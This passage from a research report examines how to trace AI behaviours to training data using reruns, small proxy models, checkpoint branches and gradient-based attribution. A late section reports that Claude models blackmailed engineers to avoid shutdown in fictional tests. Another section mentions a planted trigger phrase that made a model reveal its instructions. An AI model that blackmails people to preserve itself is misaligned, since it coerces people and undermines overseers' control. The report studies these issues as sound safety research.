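| Order of the data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Nondeterminism in cuDNN | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

Nondeterminism in the library alone made the models differ about as much as new initial weights did. To find out why, Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and left everything else the same. After three passes over the data, one model was 41% accurate and the other 31%, though both ended at about 90%. When they repeated this with a different weight each time, the models varied roughly as much as in the rows of the table. A small language model gave similar results, but in networks with only one layer, the changed run stayed close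 to the original throughout training.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) replicated the result with short training runs. Two models trained identically except for a slight change to one initial weight disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. According to Khatri, Zhuang and colleagues found in 2022 that nondeterminism in the implementation causes about as much variation as changing the seed.

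In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured when during training a network is most sensitive to small changes in its weights. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies deterministically on the same batches in the same order. To compare the finished networks, they measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between their weights. A large rise means the two copies ended up in separate low-loss regions.

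Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight in an image classifier at the start of training made the copies diverge. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point only very large changes had an effect. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches, and using wider networks with fewer layers all made training more stable, but even the most stable combination they tried was still sensitive at the start. Unlike in the one-weight example, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially.

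Summers and Dinneen had found that it mattered less whether runs began to vary early or late in training. When they trained their classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the runs vary, the final accuracies were nearly as spread out as when the runs varied from the start. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, while Summers and Dinneen let new differences enter at every later step. Real nondeterminism also enters at every step, but each disturbance is tiny, so the earliest ones may matter most.

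### The same language model, trained three times

Results from image classifiers and small language models might not hold for larger language models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, therefore repeated the pretraining of a language model with a billion weights. The model came from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each dataset at that size. The original run processed 100 billion tokens in 69,369 steps. The researchers repeated it twice with the same seed, code and data but on different chips. Each rerun started from exactly the same initial weights as the original and took about 745 chip-hours.

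In a separate test of the first 100 steps, the weights of runs with the same seed differed after a single step, by about 2.5 millionths of their size. The loss, printed to four digits, was the same in each pair of runs until somewhere between steps 7 and 26. By step 100, the weights were 2% apart. It made almost no difference whether the two copies ran on the same machine or on different machines of the same type.

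By step 2,500 of the full run, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 86% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. By the end, it was 94%. The models still predicted text about equally well. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss on new text stayed within 0.011 of the average for the three original models trained on that dataset, and those three differed from the average by up to 0.008.

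Chang and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training and measured how often each one refused each of 3,212 test items, generating 20 responses per item. For each pair of models, they correlated the refusal rates across the items. They corrected the correlations for random variation in the sampled responses, so two identical models should have a correlation of about 1.

| What the two models shared | Correlation of refusal rates |
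|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.814 |

Using the same seed closed only about 18% of the gap between models from different seeds and models from a single run. Even that small benefit is uncertain. The difference of 0.030 has a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.040, but that interval accounts only for the choice of test items, and the researchers had just three pairs of pretraining runs of each kind. On another set of items, runs with the same seed had a lower correlation (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

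The researchers also trained pairs of models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order. Both kinds of pair had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The different chips don't seem to explain the results either. The two reruns used the same type of chip, and their correlation with each other was only 0.011 higher than the first rerun's correlation with the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

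Post-training was much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated it on twelve models with the same seeds but divided part of the work differently among the chips. Each pair of copies had slightly different weights, but their refusal rates had an average correlation of 0.9999. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that trained networks are usually more stable than new ones, although in some cases more pretraining made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Fixing the seed therefore probably removes much more noise from an experiment on post-training data than from one on pretraining data.

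### Whether the data or the run matters more

The same study also compared 150 models across all 25 datasets. The average correlation between two models' refusal rates was 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 if they came from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 if the data also differed. Which items a model refused therefore depended much more on the run than on the data.

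A model's overall refusal rate depended more on the data. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models in their average refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The intervals are wide, with the one for the dataset running from 12% to 70%. Still, like the PolyPythias results, these figures support measuring an average over many items rather than a single answer.

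One run per dataset is not enough, even for comparing average refusal rates. Comparing one model from each of two datasets gave a result that contradicted the average of all six models per dataset in 23.4% of cases. A single model's average rate estimated its dataset's rate with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0 points. These comparisons were between whole datasets, and removing a small R would usually have less effect than replacing the entire corpus.

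The pattern of refusals was distinctive enough to identify the run that produced it. Given one model's refusal rates, the researchers could pick out another model from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates every time. With a random 50 items, they could do so 98% of the time. When they tried to identify the dataset of a model from a run they had not used as a reference, they were right in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by chance.

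The automatic classifier used to identify refusals missed some, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs did. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.20 for models with 150 million weights, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at a billion. Three sizes on one dataset are too few to show whether the gap would shrink in a frontier model.

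### What exact repetition requires

Training is bitwise reproducible if two runs produce the same bits in every weight. This requires the software to do every sum in a fixed order, use the same kernels, and load the same batch at each step, even if the run stops and restarts. Each checkpoint has to include the state of the random-number generators and of the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. The software also has to divide work among chips in the same way, unless the order of its sums doesn't depend on that division. The developer also needs a record of every manual intervention.

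Google said that restarting PaLM's training from a checkpoint gave exactly the same results as the original run, partly because the contents of each batch depended only on the step number. Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, write that the industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice, but they don't name any developers that use it.

Hatta cites evidence that training can be repeated exactly, at least on a modest scale. A team led by Chen recorded and replayed the sources of randomness in training, and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. But according to Hatta's summary of PyTorch's documentation, training can be repeatable only on a given platform and software release. If someone investigates a model two years after its training, the developer may have replaced both the chips and the software.

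Fixing the order of sums also slows training. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, has a deterministic mode that makes the processing units add their contributions in turn. Qiang and colleagues report that this reduces the speed of the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. Much of the loss comes from units waiting for each other. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that different units add to different parts of the gradient at any moment, which made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

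The whole run slows down much less, because this calculation is only part of each training step. Running 37.9% slower makes the calculation take 61% longer. If it normally takes up 15% of the training time, the whole run takes about 9% longer. For a model the size of Grok 4, at the earlier estimate of $694 million per run, that would add about $64 million.

### A repeatable run is still a single run

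Exact repetition would help someone investigate an existing model. It could confirm that the data and code on file produced the model, and an unexpected difference between two reruns would point to a hardware fault or a missing record. It would also settle how this particular model would have turned out without R, which is the question MAGIC addresses.

That answer may still reveal little about R. Removing R changes the gradient for the first batch that contained it, usually by far more than a rounding error. From then on, the two runs can drift apart for reasons unrelated to R's content. In each experiment by Kwok and colleagues, the two copies trained deterministically, but changing one weight at the start still made them diverge.

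In a hypothetical example, a deterministic run on all the data produces a model that flatters the user in 28% of its answers, and a run without R produces one that does so in 23%. Repeating both runs would give the same figures every time. But removing a random web page might have changed the rate just as much, so finding out whether R encourages flattery still requires runs with several random seeds.

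Deterministic training could make paired runs more useful when R first appears late in training or is part of the fine-tuning data, because the two runs may then stay close. When R is scattered throughout the pretraining data, the runs separate in the first few batches, when training is most sensitive.

Researchers who want the average effect of R don't need exact repetition, because nondeterminism averages out along with the other sources of variation between runs. Removing it while still varying the seed would probably not reduce the spread much. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, accuracy varied almost as much with only one source of randomness active as with all of them. If determinism adds 9% to the cost of a run, 12 deterministic runs cost about as much as 13 ordinary ones, and the extra run would probably improve the precision of the average more than determinism would.

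## Retraining smaller models or only part of the run

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a frontier training run, so they have to use a cheaper substitute. They can train much smaller models with and without R, resume the large model's training from a checkpoint, or share one full run among many experiments. Applying the result of any of these to the full-sized model requires an assumption. The table uses the earlier estimate of $694 million for a run the size of Grok 4's.

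| Substitute | What researchers retrain | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | A smaller model, from the start | $4 million per run, at 1/175 of the compute | R affects small and large models in the same way |
| Branch from a checkpoint | The last tenth of the large run, for example | $69 million per run | What the model learned from R before the checkpoint doesn't matter |
| Shared run | The whole large model, once, for ten experiments | $69 million per experiment | The experiments don't affect one another |

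### How small models respond to the same data

*Small-to-Large Generalization* tests the assumption behind *proxy models* by comparing language models with 40 million to 760 million weights. The researchers trained models of each size on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from automatic methods for selecting useful text. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so a model with a thirteenth of the weights took about 1/175 of the compute. For each of six test sets, they then correlated the small models' losses with the large models' across the ten datasets.

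On most of the test sets, the losses of the models with 57 million weights closely tracked those of the models with 760 million, so a dataset that gave the small models a low loss generally gave the large ones a low loss too. The smallest models, which used 1/370 as much compute as the largest, tracked them well on four test sets. The exceptions were SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

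This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. A model trained only on Wikipedia is very different from one trained on text selected for a particular task, and differences that large probably show up at any model size. Removing one source from a mixed corpus changes much less. The gap in compute was also modest by frontier standards. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 550 billion tokens takes about 20,000 times less compute than training Grok 4 did, a gap more than fifty times the largest in the study.

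Proxy models can be informative even about tasks they can't do, because the loss can show that data helped when the model still gets the question wrong. On HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of common sense, some of the small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses rose and fell with those of the large models.

Picking out individual documents seems harder than comparing whole datasets. In another experiment, the researchers estimated datamodels for proxy models of several sizes and used them to choose training text for a model with 760 million weights. The chosen text worked better than random text at every proxy size, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, a far smaller gap than 175-fold.

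Small models were better substitutes for large ones in image classification. On ImageNet, attribution scores calculated from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's response to retraining on random subsets of the data almost as well as its own scores did. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 for the small networks and 0.21 for the large one, so both predictions were weak.

### How often a small experiment picks the right dataset

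Developers can't work out from a correlation how often a decision based on small models would be wrong. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DataDecide* with their full collection of 1,050 models, in 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion weights. Some of the training datasets are versions of a single corpus with some material removed, such as computer code or Reddit posts.

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues named as the winner the dataset whose billion-weight models had the higher average accuracy over ten tests and three seeds. They then checked whether comparing smaller models gave the same winner. Models with 150 million weights, which take about 1/44 of the compute, gave the same winner for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

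An error rate of one in five may be acceptable for choosing between two similar datasets, but it is high for establishing a cause. The 80% is also an average over easy and hard pairs. A corpus with Reddit and the same corpus without it are probably harder to rank than two unrelated corpora.

Some of the errors come from chance. For some datasets, the standard deviation between billion-weight runs was as high as two percentage points on most tests, so even the dataset judged best at that size may sometimes not be the best. More seeds would reduce this noise, but not the error caused by real differences between small and large models. If R lowers flattery by one point in small models and raises it by five in large ones, a hundred small runs will make researchers more confident in a wrong prediction for large models.

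How well small models predicted the best dataset depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they did so with 100,000 times less compute than the large models. HellaSwag required far more compute, and SocialIQA, which covers social situations, was hard to predict at every size. Predictions improved considerably when they were based on the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. With such measurements, models using 0.01% of the large models' compute picked the right dataset more than 80% of the time on several tests, including HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems.

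Magnusson and colleagues also tried training models at several sizes and extrapolating the trend for each dataset. None of the eight versions they tested was better for choosing between datasets than ranking them at a single size with the same amount of compute. Experiments at several sizes can show whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size, but extrapolating the trend to a much larger model doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

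### How the learning rate can reverse a result

Even at one model size, a comparison between datasets may depend on settings that seem unrelated to the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million weights on two versions of a web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. Averaged over three seeds, the version with more duplicates gave better results at one typical learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate.

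A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. After one gradient step with learning rate η, the loss on the test text changes by about

−ηa + η²c/2,

where a measures how well the step lines up with the direction that improves the test loss, and c measures how sharply that loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 10 and c = 100, while dataset B has a = 9 and c = 60 (the numbers are invented). At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.095 and B by 0.087, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.5 and B by 0.6.

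With a very small learning rate, the curvature of the loss hardly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small proxy models at a rate far below the usual one. They ranked 23 datasets using models with 125 million weights and compared the result with a ranking from billion-weight models, whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. When they trained the small models at a rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation was above 0.95.

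This remedy is designed to find the dataset that will work best after a developer has tuned everything else. It is less clearly suited to tracing a behaviour, because a model trained at a tiny learning rate learns little, and the evidence for the remedy concerns loss on general text. A researcher tracing a behaviour could instead repeat the proxy experiment at two or three ordinary learning rates and distrust any effect that changes sign between them.

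### Behaviours that small models lack

A proxy can't show what caused a behaviour it never displays. If a small model never blackmails anyone, f(S) and f(S without R) are both zero, so the measured effect of R is zero whatever R contains.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers replaced 0.09% of the pretraining data with artificial school mathematics problems and trained models of four sizes. The models with 546 million weights or more learned to solve such problems, but the model with 179 million did not. Anyone who had trained only the smallest model would have concluded that the problems had no effect. In the same experiments, putting test answers in the training data had a visible effect on small models, but the effect grew with model size.

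A graded measurement can sometimes help, because training on R might slightly raise the probability that a small model assigns to a threatening email, even if the model would never write one. But some behaviours depend on abilities that the small model lacks. To blackmail someone, a model has to find a secret in a set of messages, connect it with a threat to itself, and use it as leverage. If the small model can't follow the messages, a change in the probability it assigns to a threatening sentence is weak evidence of what a capable model would do.

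### Resuming from a checkpoint

Researchers can avoid the problem of scale by branching from a checkpoint of the model they are investigating. They load weights saved before the suspected data appeared in training, remove or edit that data in the batches that follow, and resume training. They also restore the optimizer state and keep the original learning-rate schedule and document order, so the edited text is the only planned change. A second branch with unedited batches is the control.

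Nadkarni and colleagues used such branches in experiments on OLMo 2, repeating 500 training steps of the 1-billion-weight model and 150 of the 7-billion-weight one. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model still answered correctly at later checkpoints, up to step 10,000 for the small model and step 30,000 for the large one.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, selected because the original run had answered them correctly. The control branches, which repeated the same stretch of training on unchanged data, answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute differences between identical repeats to the way training is spread across many chips. Without the control branches, the researchers would have had to compare an edited branch with the original checkpoint, and would have attributed to the edit a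 drop of 10 to 22 points that happened without it.

The table shows how much accuracy fell, compared with the control branches, when the researchers replaced the documents that best matched the words of each question and its answer.

| Questions | Drop with 1 billion weights | Drop with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 41.5 points | 30.0 points |
| OpenBookQA (science exams) | 18.5 points | 12.7 points |
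| MMLU (57 subjects) | 13.8 points | 38.0 points |

In every case, accuracy stayed well above the 25% to 28% that a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. As with simple facts, removing apparently relevant documents did not always prevent learning. Of the removed documents that mentioned both halves of a simple fact, only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

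The table also gives a reason for caution about using small models as proxies for large ones, since MMLU was the least affected test in the small model and the most affected in the large one. Size may not explain this, because the two experiments also differed in the questions selected, the length of the branch and the share of documents replaced.

Editing documents can be a cleaner intervention than replacing them, because replacement text might have effects of its own. Nadkarni and colleagues edited documents to study gender bias. They tested models on sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, where the model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as how much more accurate the models were when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. They then swapped the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned professions for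 which the model showed bias, left almost every other word in place, and repeated the stretch of training three times. Bias fell in models of both sizes, both for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

### What a late branch misses

A branch removes only the part of R that comes after the checkpoint. Suppose 500 documents state a certain fact and are spread evenly through the pretraining of a model the size of Grok 4. Starting a branch later makes the experiment cheaper, but it also leaves more of these documents in place:

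| Branch starts after | Documents removed | Cost of six runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the run | 500 | $8.3 billion |
| 50% | 250 | $4.2 billion |
| 90% | 50 | $833 million |
| 99% | 5 | $83 million |

If 500 documents are the only source of a fact but any ten are enough to learn it, the model will have learned the fact long before the later checkpoints. Retraining from one of those checkpoints without the last 50 documents may therefore change nothing. A near-zero result would show only that the last 50 were unnecessary after training on the other 450.

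Branching early and stopping soon has the opposite weakness. It removes the first documents that state a fact, but the model has barely begun training. If it hasn't learned the fact by step 2,150, it might still learn it from documents at step 10,000. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their branches are short and early, which limits what the results say about a finished model. To measure the full effect of data scattered through pretraining, researchers have to branch before it first appears and continue to the end, which saves almost no compute.

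Late branches work much better for data that comes late in training. If R is part of midtraining or post-training, a checkpoint from just before that stage contains nothing learned from R. Paired branches should also stay closer together at that point, so they need fewer repeats.

### Ten experiments in one run

Researchers can also use one full run to answer several questions. *Train Once, Answer All* built ten experiments into a single pretraining run of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the tokens in total. It repeated this at three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights. The control for the 1.5-billion-weight model was OLMo-2-1B, an existing public model trained on the same data in the same order apart from the changes.

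Each experiment had its own data and measurement. One inserted the answers to test questions, which raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point when the answers appeared four times and by 19 points when they appeared 144 times. Another added texts about fictional entities. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later batches. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. A third planted a trigger phrase that made the model repeat its instructions.

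Five of the ten experiments replicated earlier work that had used a separate run for each question, and all five gave the same general results. This is good evidence that sharing a run did not distort those findings much, although the effect sizes may have differed.

In the earlier 16-run design, all ten sources of data could affect the same behaviour. In a shared run, researchers attribute each change to the one experiment meant to affect that behaviour. A developer could use a shared run to remove ten small, unrelated kinds of data at once and look for ten different effects.

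With only one run in each arm, though, only a large effect on general behaviour would stand out from run-to-run variation. Researchers can partly avoid this limit when an experiment has many separate items, because they can compare items within one model. For example, they could add the answers to a random half of the test questions to the training data and use the other half as a control. They can't make this kind of comparison for a general tendency such as flattery.

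### Testing for interference

Ten experiments are independent, in the sense that the researchers need, if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not any of the others are in the run. Testing every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 full runs. The researchers instead used short branches from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B:

1. Train for a few steps with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text.
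2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not only the one whose data they added.
3. Repeat this for each experiment.
4. Train one more branch with the data for all the experiments together.

To check that this procedure could detect interference, the researchers applied it to standard tests that were likely to affect one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of any of their own experiments on another's outcome, but they left out the experiment on reciting memorised text because the procedure was unsuitable for it.

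The changes also had little effect on general ability. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the new model scored 55.15% and the public model 55.51%.

These checks make serious interference unlikely in this run. But a few steps from one checkpoint could miss an interaction that builds up over a whole run, and failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there is none. The researchers advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours or when one changes a large share of the data. That caution applies to many questions about a model's character. For instance, removing stories about rogue robots might change how often a model deceives, flatters and refuses, so it could interfere with separate experiments on all three.

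### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail by Claude

A claim Anthropic made in 2026 about its deployed Claude models shows why these distinctions matter. In fictional test scenarios published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In an explanation on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and that its post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

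This explanation contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that the behaviour came from pretraining rather than post-training, and the other is that a particular kind of pretraining text was responsible.

Anthropic has some evidence about which stage of training the misaligned behaviour came from. When it ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This suggests that its alignment training failed to remove the behaviour rather than creating it. But the scaled-down version focused on alignment data, so it is a weak test of whether other parts of post-training, such as reinforcement learning on programming tasks, contributed.

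Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider and reject that possibility in *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's technical account, partly because alignment continued to improve during further reinforcement learning. But those runs used a subset of tasks chosen to target harmlessness, so they leave the same gap. Kutasov and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They take this as a sign that the model was falling back on general expectations about AI from pretraining. That is plausible, but changing a name in the prompt doesn't show which texts those expectations came from.

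Most of the retraining experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained models underneath them. The main comparisons were as follows:

| Data added | Behaviour measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the assistant avoids harmful actions in scenarios like the tests | Average of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
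| Similar conversations in which the assistant also reasons about its values | The same average | 22% | 3% |
| Documents about Claude's intended values, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

These are good tests of possible remedies. For example, the conversations in the top two rows all showed acceptable behaviour, so the comparison supports the claim that the explanations in the answers had an effect.

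But every row describes adding data. None of the published experiments removed text about evil AIs from the pretraining data and retrained the model. In the closest test, a pretrained model was trained on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act well, then fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. It behaved better than a model that was only fine-tuned, although the stories were not about blackmail. Stories about AI can therefore change how the model behaves in these tests, but they could do so whatever originally caused the behaviour, including thrillers about human blackmailers or the many stories in which a threatened character fights back.

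The comparison model received no extra documents, so the experiment doesn't show which feature of the stories mattered. An equal number of stories about admirable people, or of neutral texts about AI, would have been a useful control. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what the stories need to contain. Their claim about where the behaviour came from is also more cautious than the one in the post on X. They write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

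The best evidence from removing training data comes from the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Filtering out text about AI made misaligned choices less common, though this effect was far less clear after post-training. The result makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but the filter removed text about AI in general, not only text about hostile AIs. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions instead of acting in a long scenario.

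A direct test of Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail would pretrain a model like Claude Sonnet 4 without text that portrays AI as hostile, pretrain another without an equal amount of other fiction, and give both the same post-training. Retraining only from a late checkpoint would be a poor substitute, because the model would already have been trained on most of the stories. Small models probably couldn't carry out the blackmail, but researchers could train models of several sizes without the stories and measure the probability each assigns to a threatening reply relative to a harmless one. If removing the stories consistently lowered that relative probability, including in models large enough to understand the scenario, the evidence for Anthropic's explanation would be much stronger.

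## Estimates calculated without retraining

Retraining a smaller model, or repeating only part of a run, still tests only the data that someone thought to remove. Calculated attribution instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every training example, without retraining on any altered dataset. If the estimates were accurate, a developer could find the documents behind a behaviour without suspecting any of them beforehand.

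### Giving each example an importance

The calculation multiplies each example's loss during training by a number w, its importance (separate from the model's own weights). An importance of 1 means ordinary training, 0 removes the example, and 0.5 makes it count half as much. The measurement f then depends on all the importances. Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is a slope that shows how much the measurement would change if example i counted slightly more or less. The first-order formula extends these slopes in a straight line:

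f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1).

Removing example i changes wᵢ from 1 to 0, so the slope ∂f/∂wᵢ is an estimate of the example's effect, f(S) − f(S without i). The estimate for a group of examples is the sum of their slopes.

Suppose a simple model predicts the average of its training data, the numbers 2, 4 and 9. It predicts 5. The slope for the 9 is (9 − 5)/3 = 1.33, so the formula predicts that removing it would lower the average to 3.67. The true result is 3. The estimate is wrong because it assumes a straight line, while the other numbers count for more and more as the 9's weight falls to zero. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

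Some errors remain even with a large training set. When either of two sources is enough to produce a behaviour, both slopes are zero, so the formula wrongly predicts that removing both would have no effect. Adding up leave-one-out effects gives the same wrong prediction.

### The inverse-Hessian influence function

Finding the slopes is easiest for models whose training ends at a single best setting of the weights. The change in a measurement m from removing example i is then approximately

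∇m · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ,

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, ∇m is the gradient of the measurement, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Without the example, the weights shift in a direction that makes its loss worse. H⁻¹ determines how far they shift, which depends on how firmly the rest of the data holds them in place, and ∇m converts the shift into a change in the measurement. If each number's loss in the averaging example is half the squared error, the 9 has a gradient of −4 and H is 3. The formula gives a shift of −1.33, as before.

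The influence function that Koh and Liang tested extrapolates in a straight line and assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. This assumption holds for logistic regression but rarely for neural networks, because their training usually stops earlier. The formula also leaves out the path that the weights took, so its estimate doesn't reflect whether an example came early or late in training.

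The Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. For GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights, it has about 15 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and breaks its part of the matrix into smaller factors. TRAK first compresses the gradients with a random projection. These shortcuts make the calculation feasible but add their own errors.

### Differentiating through the training run

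MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, doesn't need the Hessian or the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Training is a long chain of steps, and the chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the final measurement with respect to anything that went into them. The calculation has four parts:

1. Train the model once, saving enough checkpoints to reconstruct every step.
2. Calculate how the measurement depends on the final weights.
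3. Go back one step. Calculate how the importance of each example in that batch affected the measurement through this step, and how the measurement depends on the model's state before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up the contributions of each example.

This gives the exact slopes for that run, including any effect an early example had on what the model learned later. Only the extrapolation from 1 to 0 is approximate.

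To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and calculated the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With 1% of the data removed, the score for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned with LoRA, the score was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses well, while the earlier methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

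The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the test measured changes to one particular run, while the earlier methods aim at the average over many. But MAGIC's high score has held up in an independent test. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source library of attribution methods, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times:

| Method | How it treats training | Linear datamodeling score |
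|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final weights and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final weights and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

### What MAGIC requires

MAGIC needs access to the whole run, including the data in its original order, the code and the state of the optimizer. Training must be repeatable and smooth. Smooth means that a slight change in the importances changes the slopes only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, and that finding a smooth version can take work. Quirke and colleagues describe a small constant in the optimizer's formula as a sensitive setting.

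One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive to small changes at the very start of training. However, MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data in those first steps. Its near-perfect results on language models all come from fine-tuning, which is usually more stable, so they are weak evidence that it would work as well on a whole pretraining run.

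MAGIC's calculation costs three to five times as much as training the model, and it has to be repeated for each measurement. For a model the size of Grok 4, each calculation would cost $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $694 million per training run. Retraining once without a suspected source would cost less. MAGIC makes more sense when there are many suspected sources, because a single calculation covers every training example.

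The measurement also has to be differentiable, and the share of answers that flatter the user is not. Quirke and colleagues therefore sample several answers to a prompt, have another language model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and use the gradient that would make the high-scoring answers more likely. They report that an earlier project used this approach to find training data responsible for emergent misalignment, and that removing that data reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

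### Many measurements from fewer calculations

MAGIC needs 500 backward calculations to give separate results for 500 prompts. SPELL, the method in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), needs fewer. Because derivatives add, one backward calculation can measure the influences on any weighted combination of the 500 results. SPELL chooses a limited number of combinations and uses them to estimate the influences on each separate result. Each backward calculation needs an extra forward calculation.

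The table shows linear datamodeling scores for 500 test items when 1% of the training data is removed. The language model has 92 million weights, and the researchers fine-tuned it on short children's stories.

| Model | 50 calculations | 100 calculations | 500 calculations (full MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Language model | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the calculations therefore gives less than two-fifths of the full score. SPELL still does better than the other methods the researchers tried with the same number of calculations, but it loses most of MAGIC's advantage. If only 50 prompts matter, it is better to run the 50 calculations on those. For the average loss over all 500 prompts, a single backward calculation gives the exact slopes, because the average is one combination of the losses. SPELL also needs the same smooth, repeatable training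 and the same access to the run as MAGIC.

The researchers' other method, MAGE, recovered the influence scores on CIFAR-10 more accurately than SPELL, with a relative error of 0.49 compared with 0.84. But with 50 calculations, its linear datamodeling score was only 0.24. Which method looks better depends on the measure, because the relative error depends mostly on the test images with the largest influences, while the linear datamodeling score counts every image equally.

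Full MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the share of data removed grows, because its straight-line approximation extends further. On CIFAR-10, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, but its score on the language model did not fall.

### When only the final model is available

People outside the company that trained a model usually have no checkpoints and can't repeat the run. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) ask what attribution should mean for someone who has only the finished model and its training data, though for many downloadable models even the data is secret. They argue that it is unclear how such a person could determine what an example contributed during training, and propose instead to measure how sensitive the finished model is to that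 example.

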